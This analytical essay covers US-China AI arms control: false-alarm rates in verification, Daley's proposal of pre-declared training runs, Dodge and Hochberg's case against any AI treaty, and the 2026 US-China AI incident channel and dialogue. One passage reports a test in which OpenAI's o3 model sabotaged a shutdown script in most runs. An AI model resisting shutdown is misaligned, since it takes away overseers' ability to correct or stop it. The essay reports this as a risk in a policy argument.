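Alarms would be more reliable if more of the suspected projects were dangerous. If half of them had crossed the red line, 89 percent of alarms would be correct, but many dangerous projects would then already exist. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would make 81 percent of alarms correct without waiting for more crossings. Governments would probably need inspections or shared records to reduce the rate that far.

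### Trading warnings instead of limits

Rivals could agree to share such records without agreeing to any limit on AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls this arrangement "reciprocal warning" and describes it as "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". In his example, the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of compute before it started. Each could train at any scale but would have to let the other monitor its declared runs. Data centers would keep tamper-evident logs, and a joint body would compare these with chip inventories.

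An arbitrary threshold does less harm in this kind of agreement because crossing it only requires a country to report. If a country had to declare a training run 60 days in advance and the run took 30 days, its rival would have three months before the model was finished. Declarations would also make other intelligence more useful. If they let analysts rule out 800 of the 950 harmless projects in the example above, 73 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

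Daley thinks such a deal is plausible if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither believes that a small lead will become permanent. If the leader expects a sudden, decisive jump to let it win for good, it has no reason to warn anyone, even though the prospect of such a jump makes a warning more valuable to the country behind.

The monitoring logs that prove compliance can also reveal how a company works and how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Daley expects a cycle in which a country that fears spying shares less, its rival remains doubtful and demands more, and those demands increase the fear. He wants engineers to design monitoring that reveals only whether a country complied, though nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

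Technical evidence would not settle how much checking is enough. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

He also warns that a system that detects a training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". Even a declaration made promptly would cover only training, not the extra copies of an existing model that a company might run to speed up its research.

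### The case against any AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects limits of every kind. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and companies treat it as law. They also think that China is behind in models and chips, and that slowing everyone down would help it catch up.

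They consider verification nearly impossible because AI is a general-purpose technology. A single model might draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins, with no change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access. They cite estimates that US control over these supplies might last five to ten years.

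The strongest argument comes from history. A visible red line does not help if nobody will act when someone crosses it. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it, and the Iran deal had a similar problem.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification applies better to using AI than to training it. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and they too treat chips as the supply that governments can restrict. Their examples of smuggling and rented cloud access show that enforcement is imperfect, but those gaps would weaken export controls as well as a treaty.

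Their advice to move as fast as possible also does little about loss of control. They describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown, and in seven of 100 when it was. They conclude that the spread of advanced AI needs controlling. But if such behavior became dangerous in a more capable model, building that model first would not protect the United States.

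### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have started with less than Daley proposes. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

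On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about which incidents a government must report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

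Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach in Australia would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

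Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Even then, a government could pass on only what its companies had noticed, and in the Medicare case noticing might have taken weeks. The channel could help prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But governments would use it only after an incident, while Daley's declarations would come before a model existed.

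Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control.

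A rule requiring a human to take part is simple enough to serve as a focal point. But Bessent described it once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations, and he did not specify what the human has to do. The rule also concerns the use of AI in war, so a country could follow it while fully automating its AI research.

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a change from his position in September. He didn't say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according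 to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Neither government proposed a limit on training compute, AI capabilities or automated research in any of these announcements. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thought Trump was willing to talk partly because Trump was confident that the United States was ahead.
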